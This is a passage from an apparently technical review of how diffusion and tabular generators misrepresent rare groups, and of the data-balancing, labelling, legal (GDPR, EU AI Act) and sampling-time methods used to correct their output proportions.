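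Common values survived much better. The share of divorced people was 13.61% in the training data and 13.72% in the output. In absolute terms, the error for the "Other" race was only 0.38 percentage points, half the error for Black people. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), generators may fit the dominant categories too closely and represent rare ones poorly, which could explain the losses.

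Factors other than a group's size also affect how its share changes in the generated data. In Hu and Pang's test on bank customers, customers in Spain and Germany were almost equally common in the training data, but Spain's share fell from 25.16% to 22.99% in the generated data, while Germany's rose from 25.20% to 25.71%.

Synthetic data can underrepresent people in rare groups and may also expose more about them. *SoK* (2026) tested how well an attacker who knows a few facts about a person can use synthetic records to work out the rest. For TabDDPM trained on 10,000 Adult records, the attack's average score was 8.4% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, and 1.2% for White people. Few synthetic records share a rare combination of traits, so each one is easier to trace to a real person.

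### Discarding, repeating and reweighting

Discarding records is the simplest way to balance a dataset, but it can worsen image quality, as Pal and colleagues found for women's faces in FFHQ. Quality also fell with FairFace, where FID was worse for every group after balancing, even though they trained for 50 passes on the smaller balanced subsets and only 30 on the full collection.

| FairFace group | Full collection | Balanced subset |
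|---|---|---|
| Women | 19.78 | 22.47 |
| Men | 19.51 | 23.50 |
| Young | 17.39 | 23.04 |
| Old | 25.57 | 28.54 |
| Black | 24.98 | 30.59 |
| White | 24.19 | 28.06 |
| Other races | 18.26 | 25.01 |

The results for Black and White faces are especially discouraging. Balancing raised both groups' share of the training data, but the dataset was smaller and the generated faces did not become more realistic.

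Oversampling keeps all the data and repeats the rare examples. In Adult's training file, each of the 23 spouses of armed forces members would have to appear about 651 times to match the largest group. The file would grow to 104,832 records without adding any new people, and each pass through it would take about three times as long. Any accidental pattern among the 23 would be repeated across a seventh of the training data. If three of them were nurses, nurses would make up 13% of that group. Repetition also makes a diffusion model more likely to copy its training examples.

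Reweighting the loss, as OpenAI did to undo the effect of its filter, has the same average effect as repetition without storing copies. To balance the groups, each record needs the following weight:

weight = target share / actual share

Giving the seven statuses equal shares requires weights from 0.31 to 202. Very large weights make training erratic. In random batches of 256 records, a spouse of an armed forces member would appear in about one batch in six and would then count as much as 202 records of average weight.

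A standard formula for the effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For Adult's training file, this gives an effective sample size of about 1,016, so an average over the 32,561 weighted records is about as precise as one over 1,016 equally weighted records, assuming the groups are equally varied. That is much better than the 161 records left after discarding, because reweighting still uses everyone in the larger groups. The rarest status accounts for most of the loss. Balancing only the other six would give an effective sample size of about 7,560. A developer should therefore check how much the rarest value reduces the effective sample size before trying to balance every value.

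### Collecting data to meet quotas

Collecting selectively is the most direct solution when the rare group is common in some available source. Suppose 20% of the records in a register of military families are of people married to members of the armed forces. Finding 5,000 of them would take about 25,000 draws instead of 7 million. The next rarest status, married with an absent spouse, would then require the most draws, about 390,000 from the general population.

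*Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, describes a method called data distribution tailoring, which collects records from several sources to meet a quota for each group. The user sets the quotas, and an algorithm repeatedly chooses a source and draws a record from it. It keeps the record if that person's group is still below its quota and discards it otherwise. If each group's share of every source is known, dynamic programming can find the sequence of choices with the lowest expected cost, but the number of situations to consider grows so quickly that this is practical only for small quotas. A simpler algorithm for two groups draws from the best source for whichever group is behind.

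Each group's share of a source is often unknown. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (2022) studies this problem, as when pollsters can collect data in several cities without knowing who lives in each. The convex hull is the set of proportions that a mixture of the sources can produce. If widowed people make up 3% of one city and 10% of another, no mixture of random samples from the two can be more than 10% widowed. Reaching one-seventh would require another source or discarding some of the people who aren't widowed.

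Setting quotas in advance also helps when choosing a subset of existing data. *Target-Stratified Fair Range Summaries* (2026) compared this with drawing a sample first and repairing its proportions afterwards, to find a small subset that still represents a dataset's different regions. For one type of target, fixed quotas made the subsets 23.5–25.9% smaller on the Adult dataset and 20.9–24.3% smaller on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The advantage grew considerably when the researchers combined several attributes. However, quotas cannot supply records for a combination of attributes that is missing from the original dataset.

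Targeted sources can introduce new skews. People in a register of military families may be younger than other married people, or live in different places, so a dataset could have equal numbers of people in each marital status but a distorted age distribution. Quotas also require knowing each person's group before deciding whether to keep their record, which adds labelling work. According to *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms*, data collected to meet one definition of fairness may not suit another if the project's goals change.

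### Adding synthetic examples

A developer could also train one generator to fill gaps in another's training data. Ordinary generated records do not help, because they have roughly the same imbalance as the originals. *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness* (2024) found that adding up to 150,000 TabDDPM records to Adult's training data left the attribute distributions close to the originals. At the 0.01% share that Hu and Pang found, a developer would have to generate about 50 million records to get 5,000 for spouses of armed forces members.

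The generator therefore has to produce the rare group on request. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes two ways to do this. CTGAN, a GAN for tables, selects category values during training so that rare ones appear more often. A newer method uses conditional diffusion models to add data where real examples are scarce. The paper warns that a generator that fails to learn how the columns relate to each other adds artefacts instead of increasing the effective sample size. That risk is greatest for the smallest groups. A generator can produce 5,000 records from 23 real people, but it can learn how the group differs from everyone else only from those 23.

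Synthetic data works better when the smaller group is still large. *TabSCM* (2026) tested several generators by adding records to the smaller income class in Adult, where the ratio was 3 to 1, and to the smaller class in HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan applications. Classifiers did best when the added records came from diffusion-based generators, and on HELOC their error rates returned to about the level achieved with the original balanced data. Both tests added records to the class being predicted, and each class had thousands of examples, so the results are weak evidence about a group of 23.

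Results for sensitive attributes are more mixed. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) added synthetic records to balance both income and race in Adult, then trained an income classifier. Before balancing, the difference in error rates between racial groups was 0.092 and accuracy was 86.8%. Adding records from CTGAN reduced the difference to 0.057 and accuracy to 84.6%. Adding records from SMOTE-NC, which interpolates between existing records, raised the difference to 0.112 and reduced accuracy to 83.7%. Equal counts alone were not enough to make the classifier fairer. Neither method is a diffusion model, and the test measured the classifier's predictions, not the groups in a generator's output.

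### Attributes left out of the balancing

Balancing one attribute can also change others that the developer did not consider. In Adult's training file, 13,193 of the 21,790 men are listed as husbands and 1,568 of the 10,771 women as wives. Together, these spouses make up 45% of the records. If the developer balances sex by reweighting, the spouses' share drops to 38%, because a smaller share of the women than of the men are listed as spouses. This moves the split between spouses and everyone else further from even. About 81% of the spouses are still men after reweighting.

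Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied a similar problem in photographs. Developers can repeat or discard pictures until each labelled object appears equally often with men and women, but combinations of objects may still differ between the sexes. Suppose half the men appear with both a dog and a pizza and the other half with neither, while half the women appear with only a dog and half with only a pizza. Each object then appears in half of each sex's pictures, but every picture with both objects shows a man. Pictures of men and women can also differ in ways nobody has labelled, such as their colours or the distance between a person and an object.

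The researchers tested several remedies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using 28,487 training pictures and 51 types of object. Balancing every combination of these objects would require about 2 quadrillion separate groups of pictures for each sex.

They trained object classifiers and captioning models, not image generators. The table gives results for one classifier and three captioning models. Accuracy is mean average precision, and higher is better. Leakage measures how much more the predicted objects reveal about a person's sex than the true objects do. The ratio measures how unevenly the model predicts men and women when the people in the pictures are masked, and a ratio of 1 is even. Zero is ideal for leakage and for caption bias.

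| Training data | Accuracy | Ratio | Leakage | Caption bias: ClipCap | Caption bias: BLIP-2 | Caption bias: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Repeating pictures | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Discarding pictures | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Reweighting the loss | 64.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Synthetic people | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

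Balancing the labelled objects made caption bias worse in ClipCap but reduced it in the other two models. Discarding pictures lowered accuracy the most and hardly reduced leakage. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety made the classifier rely more on the remaining features, including those linked to sex. Reweighting preserved more accuracy and reduced leakage, but worsened the ratio.

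The last row shows their own method. They masked the people in each photograph and used a diffusion model to paint in either a man or a woman, producing 30 versions of each. They kept the version of each that best matched the prompt, the original objects and the original colours. Because each scene now appears once with a man and once with a woman, everything outside the painted area is balanced, whether or not anyone has labelled it, and there is no need to count cells.

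The method worked less well when Hirota and colleagues kept the real pictures and added only the missing versions. Leakage was 8.1 instead of 7.5, and the ratio was 4.6 instead of 1.1. The method can remove differences inside the area where people are painted in, such as a tendency to give women brighter clothes, only by filtering out the worst examples. An image generator trained on these pictures might learn those differences, along with any visible flaws in the painting.

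## Getting the labels: consent, law and contested categories

Developers can balance a dataset only on attributes that someone has recorded. They often have annotators or a classifier guess sex and age from a photograph, but marital status does not show in a face. The Adult dataset distinguishes divorced from widowed people only because people reported their marital status in a census. A generated portrait has no marital status to count, so balancing on this attribute matters mainly for synthetic records.

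### Two ways to build a diverse set of faces

FairFace, which several of the studies above used, relies on annotators' guesses about race. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it mostly from photographs on Flickr. They first had annotators label 7,125 randomly chosen faces and used the labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and left out the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

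Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, sex and age group of each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if those workers did not agree either. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces for which its prediction differed from the label. Discarding the disputed faces probably removed some people whose appearance fits no single category.

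*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), for which Sony AI paid people around the world to submit photographs of themselves. The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and professional annotators marked only visible features, such as the outline of the body.

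| | FairFace | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 108,501 | 10,318 |
| People | Not stated | 1,981 |
| Countries | Number not stated | 81 countries and areas |
| Source of images | Flickr, with some from Twitter and news sites | The participants |
| Source of race or ancestry labels | Three or more annotators | The participants |
| Consent of the people shown | None described | Signed and revocable |
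| Cost | Not stated | $308,500 for images, about $450,000 in fixed costs |
| Open to model training | Yes | No, except for methods that detect or reduce bias |

FairFace contains only pictures with Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use. But such a licence comes from the photographer, who may not be the person in the picture. Xiang and colleagues argue that many developers wrongly assume these licences settle the privacy question.

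FHIBE's participants signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony releases a new version without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). A withdrawal cannot undo software that others have already derived from the data. That limit would matter far more if developers could train generators on FHIBE, because removing one photograph's influence from a trained network is much harder than deleting a file.

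Consent made the photographs expensive. Sony AI bought 28,703 images at an average of $10.75 each and published 36% of them, so each published image cost about $30, or about $74 with fixed costs. Neither figure includes the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At the same price and rejection rate, the images alone for a dataset as large as FairFace would cost about $3.2 million. By comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite a cost of $1.08 per image for GeoDE, which does not feature people.

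The rejected images show how hard it is to buy reliable labels. Sony AI rejected 6,868 images for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person shown, and these were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. Vendors had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged fraud. Higher pay can help fill a quota for a rare group, but it also gives people a reason to claim falsely that they belong to it.

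FHIBE is not fully balanced. According to Hutiri and Hoag, Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in each of 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry ended up overrepresented. Participants also had to pass a short English test, which must have kept some people out.

FHIBE's terms of use prohibit training an ordinary image generator on it. Users may train only methods for detecting or mitigating bias, which might include a component that corrects the proportions in a generator's output. Users also may not infer the participants' gender, race or other sensitive characteristics. Checking an attribute classifier against the participants' own answers would probably break that rule, although Xiang and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP. They found that CLIP often got the gender wrong for people whose hairstyles did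 not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he".

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to some kinds of personal data. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of data that reveal any of the following, unless an exception applies:

- racial or ethnic origin
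- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Marital status, sex and age are not on the list. They are still personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis to use them, but not one of the special exceptions.

Marital data can still fall under Article 9 indirectly. In a Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the name of a person's partner can reveal sexual orientation, so publishing it online counts as processing special-category data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* notes that the reasoning covers any data that may indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. The word "divorced" alone reveals little about orientation, but a record that also names the former spouse could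 fall under Article 9's prohibition.

According to the GDPR's introduction, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*, photographs are not automatically special-category data. But a record that pairs a photograph with a race label does contain such data, which Article 9 protects. A developer who balances faces by race is therefore likely to need an exception, while one who balances them only by sex or age may not.

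Explicit consent is one exception, and Sony AI designed its consent forms to comply with the GDPR. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, though it is doubtful that this covers Flickr pictures uploaded by somebody else. A third covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law allows it, as the EU's AI Act does for correcting bias.

Article 10(5) of the original Act let only providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data in exceptional cases, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems in areas such as hiring and education. Most image generators are not high-risk systems, so their developers could not have relied on this provision.

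In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The new article also covers the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, as well as the deployers of high-risk systems, a deployer being an organisation that uses a system. The reason given is that harmful bias can arise in those systems too, for example in tools that assess applications for permits. All of them must meet the same conditions:

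- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
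- The developer's records explain why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

For an image generator, the possible bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A generator that draws nearly all lawyers as men may or may not meet that test. The case is stronger if an employer uses the pictures to train software that screens applicants. For these systems, the article only gives permission and creates no duty to look for bias.

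Under these conditions, a developer could record race, balance the training data and correct the model, but would then have to delete the labels and could not reuse them for the next model. Because no other party may have access to the labels, nobody could publish a dataset like FairFace on this basis. Public datasets with race labels need another exception, such as the consent that FHIBE's participants gave.

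The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping such uses strictly necessary and clearly limited. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the final text for weakening or complicating the safeguards on special-category data. According to the regulation, the listed conditions are the same as before, but more organisations may now use the exception, so sensitive records could leak from more places.

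A separate proposal would change the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their version would state explicitly that developers may process personal data for AI without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says many developers already rely on this basis, although its legality is disputed. If adopted, the change could make it easier to use attributes such as marital status, which need only an ordinary legal basis. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

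### How the categories limit the balance

A dataset needs categories before anyone can balance it, and the choice of categories can determine whether it counts as balanced. For the FairFace dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US Census Bureau's race categories, then split some and added others. They found very few Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, so they dropped both categories. FairFace can therefore be balanced across its seven races and still have almost no faces from either group.

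The FairFace paper treats Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, though it notes that others often treat it as an ethnicity. On pictures from other sources, a classifier trained on FairFace matched the annotators' labels for 93% of White faces but only 25% of Latino ones. Random guessing among the seven groups would match 14%. If appearance is such a poor guide to the category, equal numbers of "Latino" labels may not mean equal numbers of Latino people.

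Merging categories can hide an imbalance, as with marital status in the Adult dataset. In the balanced subsets that Pal and colleagues used, White, Black and "other" faces each made up a third of the data. If the five groups inside "other" were equally common, each made up 6.7% of the images, so White faces were five times as common as East Asian ones. The original FairFace had closer to equal numbers of all seven groups. Splitting age at 40 has the same weakness, because a model could generate no children and still produce the right share of people under 40.

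Perera and Patel kept only the Black and White faces from FairFace, so their results don't show how well balancing works for the dataset's other five groups.

The usual target of 50% men and 50% women leaves no share for non-binary people. FHIBE instead records pronouns, in six categories. Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns because people tend to share them more openly than their gender identity or sex. They recorded ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries.

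These more flexible labels make it harder to define balance. FHIBE's participants could choose several ancestries, and each person counts in every group they chose. Suppose that in a set of 100 people, 50 choose only Africa, 40 only Europe and 10 both. The groups then have 60 and 50 members, a total of 110. A developer must decide whether to count the ten people twice, count each as half in each group or treat them as a third group, and each choice leads to a different "balanced" dataset. Participants could also answer "prefer not to say" for pronouns and for detailed ancestry. If refusals are more common in one group, leaving those people out introduces a new skew.

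For image generators, annotators' guesses have one advantage over self-reports, because the concern is usually about what viewers see, and viewers also judge by appearance. Perera and Patel measured perceived sex, race and age because a person's actual gender and race depend on social as well as physical factors. A guess is a reasonable label for whether someone looks like a woman to most people, but a poor one for ancestry.

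### For and against recording sensitive attributes

The main argument for recording these attributes is that a developer cannot find or correct an imbalance without them. Xiang and colleagues note that developers who have no ethically collected test data may choose not to check for bias. Detailed records can also show that the obvious remedy is wrong. In tests of face verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to the greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

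The main objection to collecting this data is that people can use it for other purposes. Hutiri and Hoag warn that publishing someone's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries, and that others could use the photographs for deepfakes. Sony AI publishes disability, pregnancy and country of residence only as totals, which protects the participants but prevents users from balancing the data by those attributes. Guessing labels avoids having to ask people, but Xiang and colleagues argue that guessed labels can reinforce stereotypes and harm the people they misdescribe. Collecting more pictures of a marginalised group can also add to the surveillance its members already face.

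The case for recording people's groups is stronger for test data than for training data. A test set can be small enough for its owner to get consent from everyone in it, whereas a large generator needs far more pictures than anyone has collected that way. If developers can reach the people in a dataset, they could ask a random sample of 1,000 which group they belong to. This would estimate a share near 50% to within about three percentage points, which is enough to reveal a serious imbalance. But to discard or reweight records, developers need to know the group for each record, and a sample provides this only for the people who were asked.

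## Correcting the proportions during or after sampling

Developers can also correct the model's output without changing the training data. They can select among finished images, change images during sampling, or retrain a small part of the model.

### Discarding surplus images

The simplest correction is to generate more images than necessary, label them with an attribute classifier and keep the same number from each group. For n independent attributes with two values each, Hu and Pang calculate that this wastes up to

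1 − 2ⁿ · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

of the images, where each p is the share of an attribute's smaller group. The rarest combination makes up p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ of the output, and a balanced set can contain only that many images of each of the 2ⁿ combinations. The table gives the waste when every smaller group has the same share.

| Attributes | Smaller groups at 10% | At 30% | At 46.37% |
|---|---|---|---|
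| 1 | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 78% | 20% |

Hu and Pang reject discarding surplus images as inefficient because diffusion sampling is slow. That is a fair objection when a group makes up 10% of the images, but their model with 46.37% men would reach an even split if about one image in 14 were discarded. The remaining images would be unchanged. For the EDM model on CIFAR-10, whose rarest class, deer, made up 7.9% of the images, discarding 21% would have balanced all ten classes.

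If a value is very rare, balancing the generated records means discarding almost all of them. In the records that TabDDPM generated from the Adult dataset, 0.01% of people were married to members of the armed forces, so a set with equal numbers of all seven marital statuses could use only 0.07% of the records.

A service that returns one picture at a time can pick a group at random and generate pictures until one matches. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the model's outputs, this takes 5.6 attempts on average. For the prompt that gave 1.3% female lawyers, it would take about 39.

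### Requesting each group by name

A conditional model avoids this waste if its conditioning input includes the attribute. Khilar generated 4,000 images with the class-conditional version of EDM, requesting equal numbers of each CIFAR-10 class. The average absolute log ratio was 0.016, below the 0.04 expected by chance in a random sample of that size. It can be this low because the request fixes the class counts in advance, so the measured counts can differ only if some images do not match their label or the classifier mislabels them.

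The drawback is that every training image needs a class label. To request faces by race, a developer would have to record race for the whole dataset, which raises the legal and practical difficulties described in the previous section.

In text-to-image models, a program can adjust the proportions by adding "male" or "female" to prompts at random. Fair Diffusion, a method by Friedrich and colleagues, checks the prompt against a table of descriptions with known skews and adds a group to the prompt with adjustable strength. ITI-Gen uses reference pictures to learn an addition to the prompt for each group. These methods do not work on unconditional models.

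### Moving half-finished images across a boundary

Hu and Pang developed PriSampler to hide the make-up of a private training set, and it does this by making the outputs balanced. It needs no retraining and works with both deterministic and stochastic samplers. The preparation has three steps:

1. Generate many images and save each one at a chosen point partway through.
2. Finish the images and label them with an attribute classifier.
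3. Use these labels to find the flat boundary that best separates the half-finished images of future men from those of future women.

To generate new images, the sampler runs to the same point and changes each half-finished image x to

x′ = x + αh

where h is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A positive α moves the image towards the men's side and a negative one towards the women's. The sampler uses each for half the images and then finishes them as usual. The table gives the results for four models that Hu and Pang trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs and ran with the DPM sampler.

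| Model | Men in training data | Men before | Men after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 10% | 7.05% | 48.25% | 22.60 | 44.70 |
| DDPM | 50% | 46.37% | 50.26% | 24.47 | 47.68 |
| VPSDE | 10% | 10.29% | 49.28% | 8.26 | 52.44 |
| VPSDE | 50% | 49.37% | 51.68% | 8.96 | 45.33 |

PriSampler corrected large skews well but greatly reduced image quality. For the VPSDE model trained on balanced data, it raised FID fivefold and moved the share of men further from 50%. Discarding 1.3% of that model's images would have been a better correction.

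Hu and Pang attribute the higher FID to reduced variety. The size of the push probably also contributes. With the DPM sampler, α was 50, and an image of pure noise at this resolution has a length of about 111, so the push is nearly half as long as the noise image (assuming h has length 1, as their formula for two attributes requires). Every image receives this push, including those already on the intended side.

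The proportions after correction may also look better than they are, because the same classifier labelled the images used to find the boundary and counted the final results.

To balance two attributes, PriSampler removes from the second direction the part that overlaps with the first:

h₂′ = h₂ − (h₂ · h₁)h₁

Moving an image along h₂′ then leaves its position relative to the first boundary unchanged. Hu and Pang tried this for sex and age on models whose training data were 30% male and 79.4% young. In 500 images from the stochastic sampler, the largest error was 7.4 percentage points, with 57.4% young people instead of 50%. Chance could account for some of that error, since the standard error is 2.2 points. In 50,000 images from the DPM sampler, the largest error was 2.7 points. These figures are totals for each attribute, so they don't show whether young women, for example, were as common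 as old men.

### How PriSampler treats marital status

For marital status in the Adult dataset, Hu and Pang find seven boundaries, each separating one status from the other six. For each status, they generate a seventh of the records by moving them to that status's side of its boundary. They never use the opposite side, because "not divorced" could mean any of the other six statuses.

The reported result is exactly on target, with all seven marital statuses at 14.28%. But PriSampler moves tabular records only at the last step, when each record already has a value in its marital status column. The boundary between "divorced" and "not divorced" can then depend almost entirely on that column, and moving a record across it may do little more than overwrite the entry. Hu and Pang attribute their success with tables to being able to change one column without affecting the others. This helps hide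 a proportion, but it could produce implausible or contradictory records, such as a 19-year-old widow or a man listed as both never married and a husband.

Their quality test might not catch such records. They train a classifier on the generated records, test it on real ones and report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For race in Adult, F1 fell only from 79.58% to 78.59% after balancing, but the classifier predicts income and may make little use of the race column. In the bank dataset, balancing people under 30 with everyone else lowered F1 from 75.75% to 69.33%. They don't report F1 for marital status.

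### Gaussian mixtures

Pal and colleagues also use the half-finished images, but they find the groups without labelled examples. They fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a collection of points as overlapping normal distributions. They use two distributions for sex or age and three for race. Fitting alternates between estimating which distribution each half-finished image belongs to and updating the distributions' means and variances. At step 350 of sampling, they replace the mean of the noise with the mean of one distribution, and generate equal numbers of images from each distribution.

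The method assumes that the distributions correspond to the groups, but this may be wrong because the fitting procedure doesn't refer to sex or race. Two clusters of noisy faces could just as well separate light backgrounds from dark ones. Pal and colleagues try to match clusters to attributes by assuming that age produces the largest differences, followed by sex and then race. That ordering comes from earlier work on how face recognition networks represent attributes, and it may not hold for noisy images.

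Their charts show less skew after the correction, whether or not the training data was balanced. They describe the corrected FFHQ model as generating more men than women, although the original model generated too many women. Taken literally, that means the correction overshot. The published FID scores are for the uncorrected models, so the correction's effect on image quality is unknown.

### Steering a whole batch

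A sampler can also correct images by adjusting them slightly at each step. One method randomly assigns each image in a batch to a group and pushes it towards that group. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) found that this distorts images that have already developed strong features of the other group. The paper proposes distribution guidance, which sets a target for the batch as a whole rather than for each image.

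At each step, a simple classifier reads the diffusion network's internal features h for all the images in the batch and estimates each image's group. The average of these estimates is the predicted make-up of the batch. A loss L measures how far this is from the target, and the sampler changes the features to reduce it:

h′ = h − γ∇L

where γ is the strength of the correction. The network then finishes its prediction from the changed features. Images near the boundary between two groups are the easiest to change, so most of the switching happens among them.

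Parihar and colleagues tested both approaches on a model trained on CelebA-HQ (30,000 celebrity faces) and generated 10,000 images per attribute. They report the fairness discrepancy, which is converted in the table to percentage points from an even split.

| Attribute | No correction | Target for each image | Target for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 12.6 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Race (Black or White) | 23.6 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
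| Eyeglasses | 17.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

For sex, this correction left about the same error as Hu and Pang's DDPM model had after training on balanced data. It did not damage image quality, and FID fell from 54.59 to 50.27. Part of that improvement occurred because the comparison set was also balanced.

The classifier needs only about 2,000 labelled images and trains in about eight minutes on one graphics card. However, the method works best on large batches. The discrepancy for sex was 0.046 with batches of 100, 0.073 with batches of 8 and 0.108 with batches of 2, compared with 0.178 without correction. A user who wants a single picture gets little benefit from a target for the batch.

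It also becomes less effective as the number of combinations grows. The discrepancy fell by 67% for the four combinations of sex and race, but for the eight combinations of sex, race and eyeglasses it fell by only 47%, from 0.768 to 0.408. These two values can be compared only with each other, because Parihar and colleagues seem to have calculated combinations differently from single attributes. One of their values, 1.444, is higher than the stated formula can produce.

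### A correction with a strength set by theory

Khilar derives the size of the push from the model's own proportions, so there is no strength to tune. Suppose the model generates class c with share m_c and the target is t_c. Changing only the shares multiplies the density of noisy images p(x) by

r(x) = (t₁/m₁) · P(1 | x) + (t₂/m₂) · P(2 | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that the model will turn the noisy image x into class c. The correction is therefore to add ∇ log r(x) to the score at every step. If automobiles make up 13% of the output and the target is 10%, their term has a factor of 0.77, and the sampler steers away from images that are likely to become automobiles. Once the class of an image is settled, r(x) hardly changes with x and the correction fades out.

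In the example of two normally distributed groups from the section on training, this correction removes only the proportions term from the score. For real images, the correction relies on a classifier for noisy images, which makes mistakes. Khilar therefore added a second round that raises the target for each class that fell short in the first. The table gives the average absolute log ratio for 2,500 images per run. The fourth column removes the 0.048 expected from chance, as in the section on samplers.

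| Run | Steering classifier | Independent classifier | Independent, without chance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.11 | 12.93 |
| One round | 0.093 | 0.107 | 0.10 | 12.95 |
| Two rounds | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.06 | 12.98 |
| Simpler version, one round | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.07 | 12.68 |

Two rounds of correction roughly halved the real imbalance and left FID unchanged. Khilar writes that a single round of either version removes about half, but according to the independent classifier, the first round of the exact version removed only about a tenth. The simpler version, which uses the class probabilities of the real data instead of the model's, did better in one round. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

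The method assumes that the model generates each class correctly and gets only the proportions wrong. That was nearly true of EDM, but not of the older DDPM model. The correction also requires a classifier gradient at each of the 256 steps. In a small artificial example, applying it only at high noise or only at low noise produced part of the effect. It is an open question at which noise levels the correction is needed on CIFAR-10.

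### Training-free correction of text-to-image models

*Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) uses eight example images per group instead of training a classifier. The method runs the sampler backwards on these images and records the network's estimate of the clean image at each noise level. The average of these estimates for a group serves as its anchor.

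The sampler first runs normally. At a chosen step, it fills the first group's quota with the images closest to the first anchor and assigns the rest to the other group. Over the following steps, it pulls each image's predicted clean version to within a distance r of its group's anchor. A smaller r enforces group membership more strictly but makes the images more alike. For Stable Diffusion, the model itself can generate the examples from prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor". A second version replaces the examples with written descriptions and uses CLIP to judge how well each image matches them.

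Tiwary and colleagues make an error in explaining bias. They write the overall score as an average of the groups' scores with fixed weights equal to the groups' shares, but the weights depend on the noisy image, as the section on training showed. Their method does not depend on this explanation, because it moves images towards the anchors directly.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version with example images lowered the fairness discrepancy for "doctor" from 0.355 to 0.001. The table gives Tiwary and colleagues' comparison with other methods, again converted to percentage points from an even split of men and women. UCE edits the layers that connect the text to the image, and ADFT fine-tunes the model towards a target distribution.

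| Method | What it trains | Doctor | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 25.1 | 16.6 |
| Fair Diffusion | Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ITI-Gen | Additions to the prompt | 5.1 | 13.0 |
| UCE | Text-to-image layers | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| ADFT | Text tokens | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Distribution guidance | A small classifier | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Score guidance, text | Nothing | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Score guidance, examples | Nothing | 0.1 | 4.0 |

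Training-free methods perform well here, and the oldest of them is the best for firefighters. The comparison is not entirely direct, because several figures are identical to those Parihar and colleagues published two years earlier and so probably come from their runs. Another comparison, for age in three groups and race in four, is invalid because Tiwary and colleagues copied figures from a table in which Parihar and colleagues had mistakenly printed the results of a different experiment.

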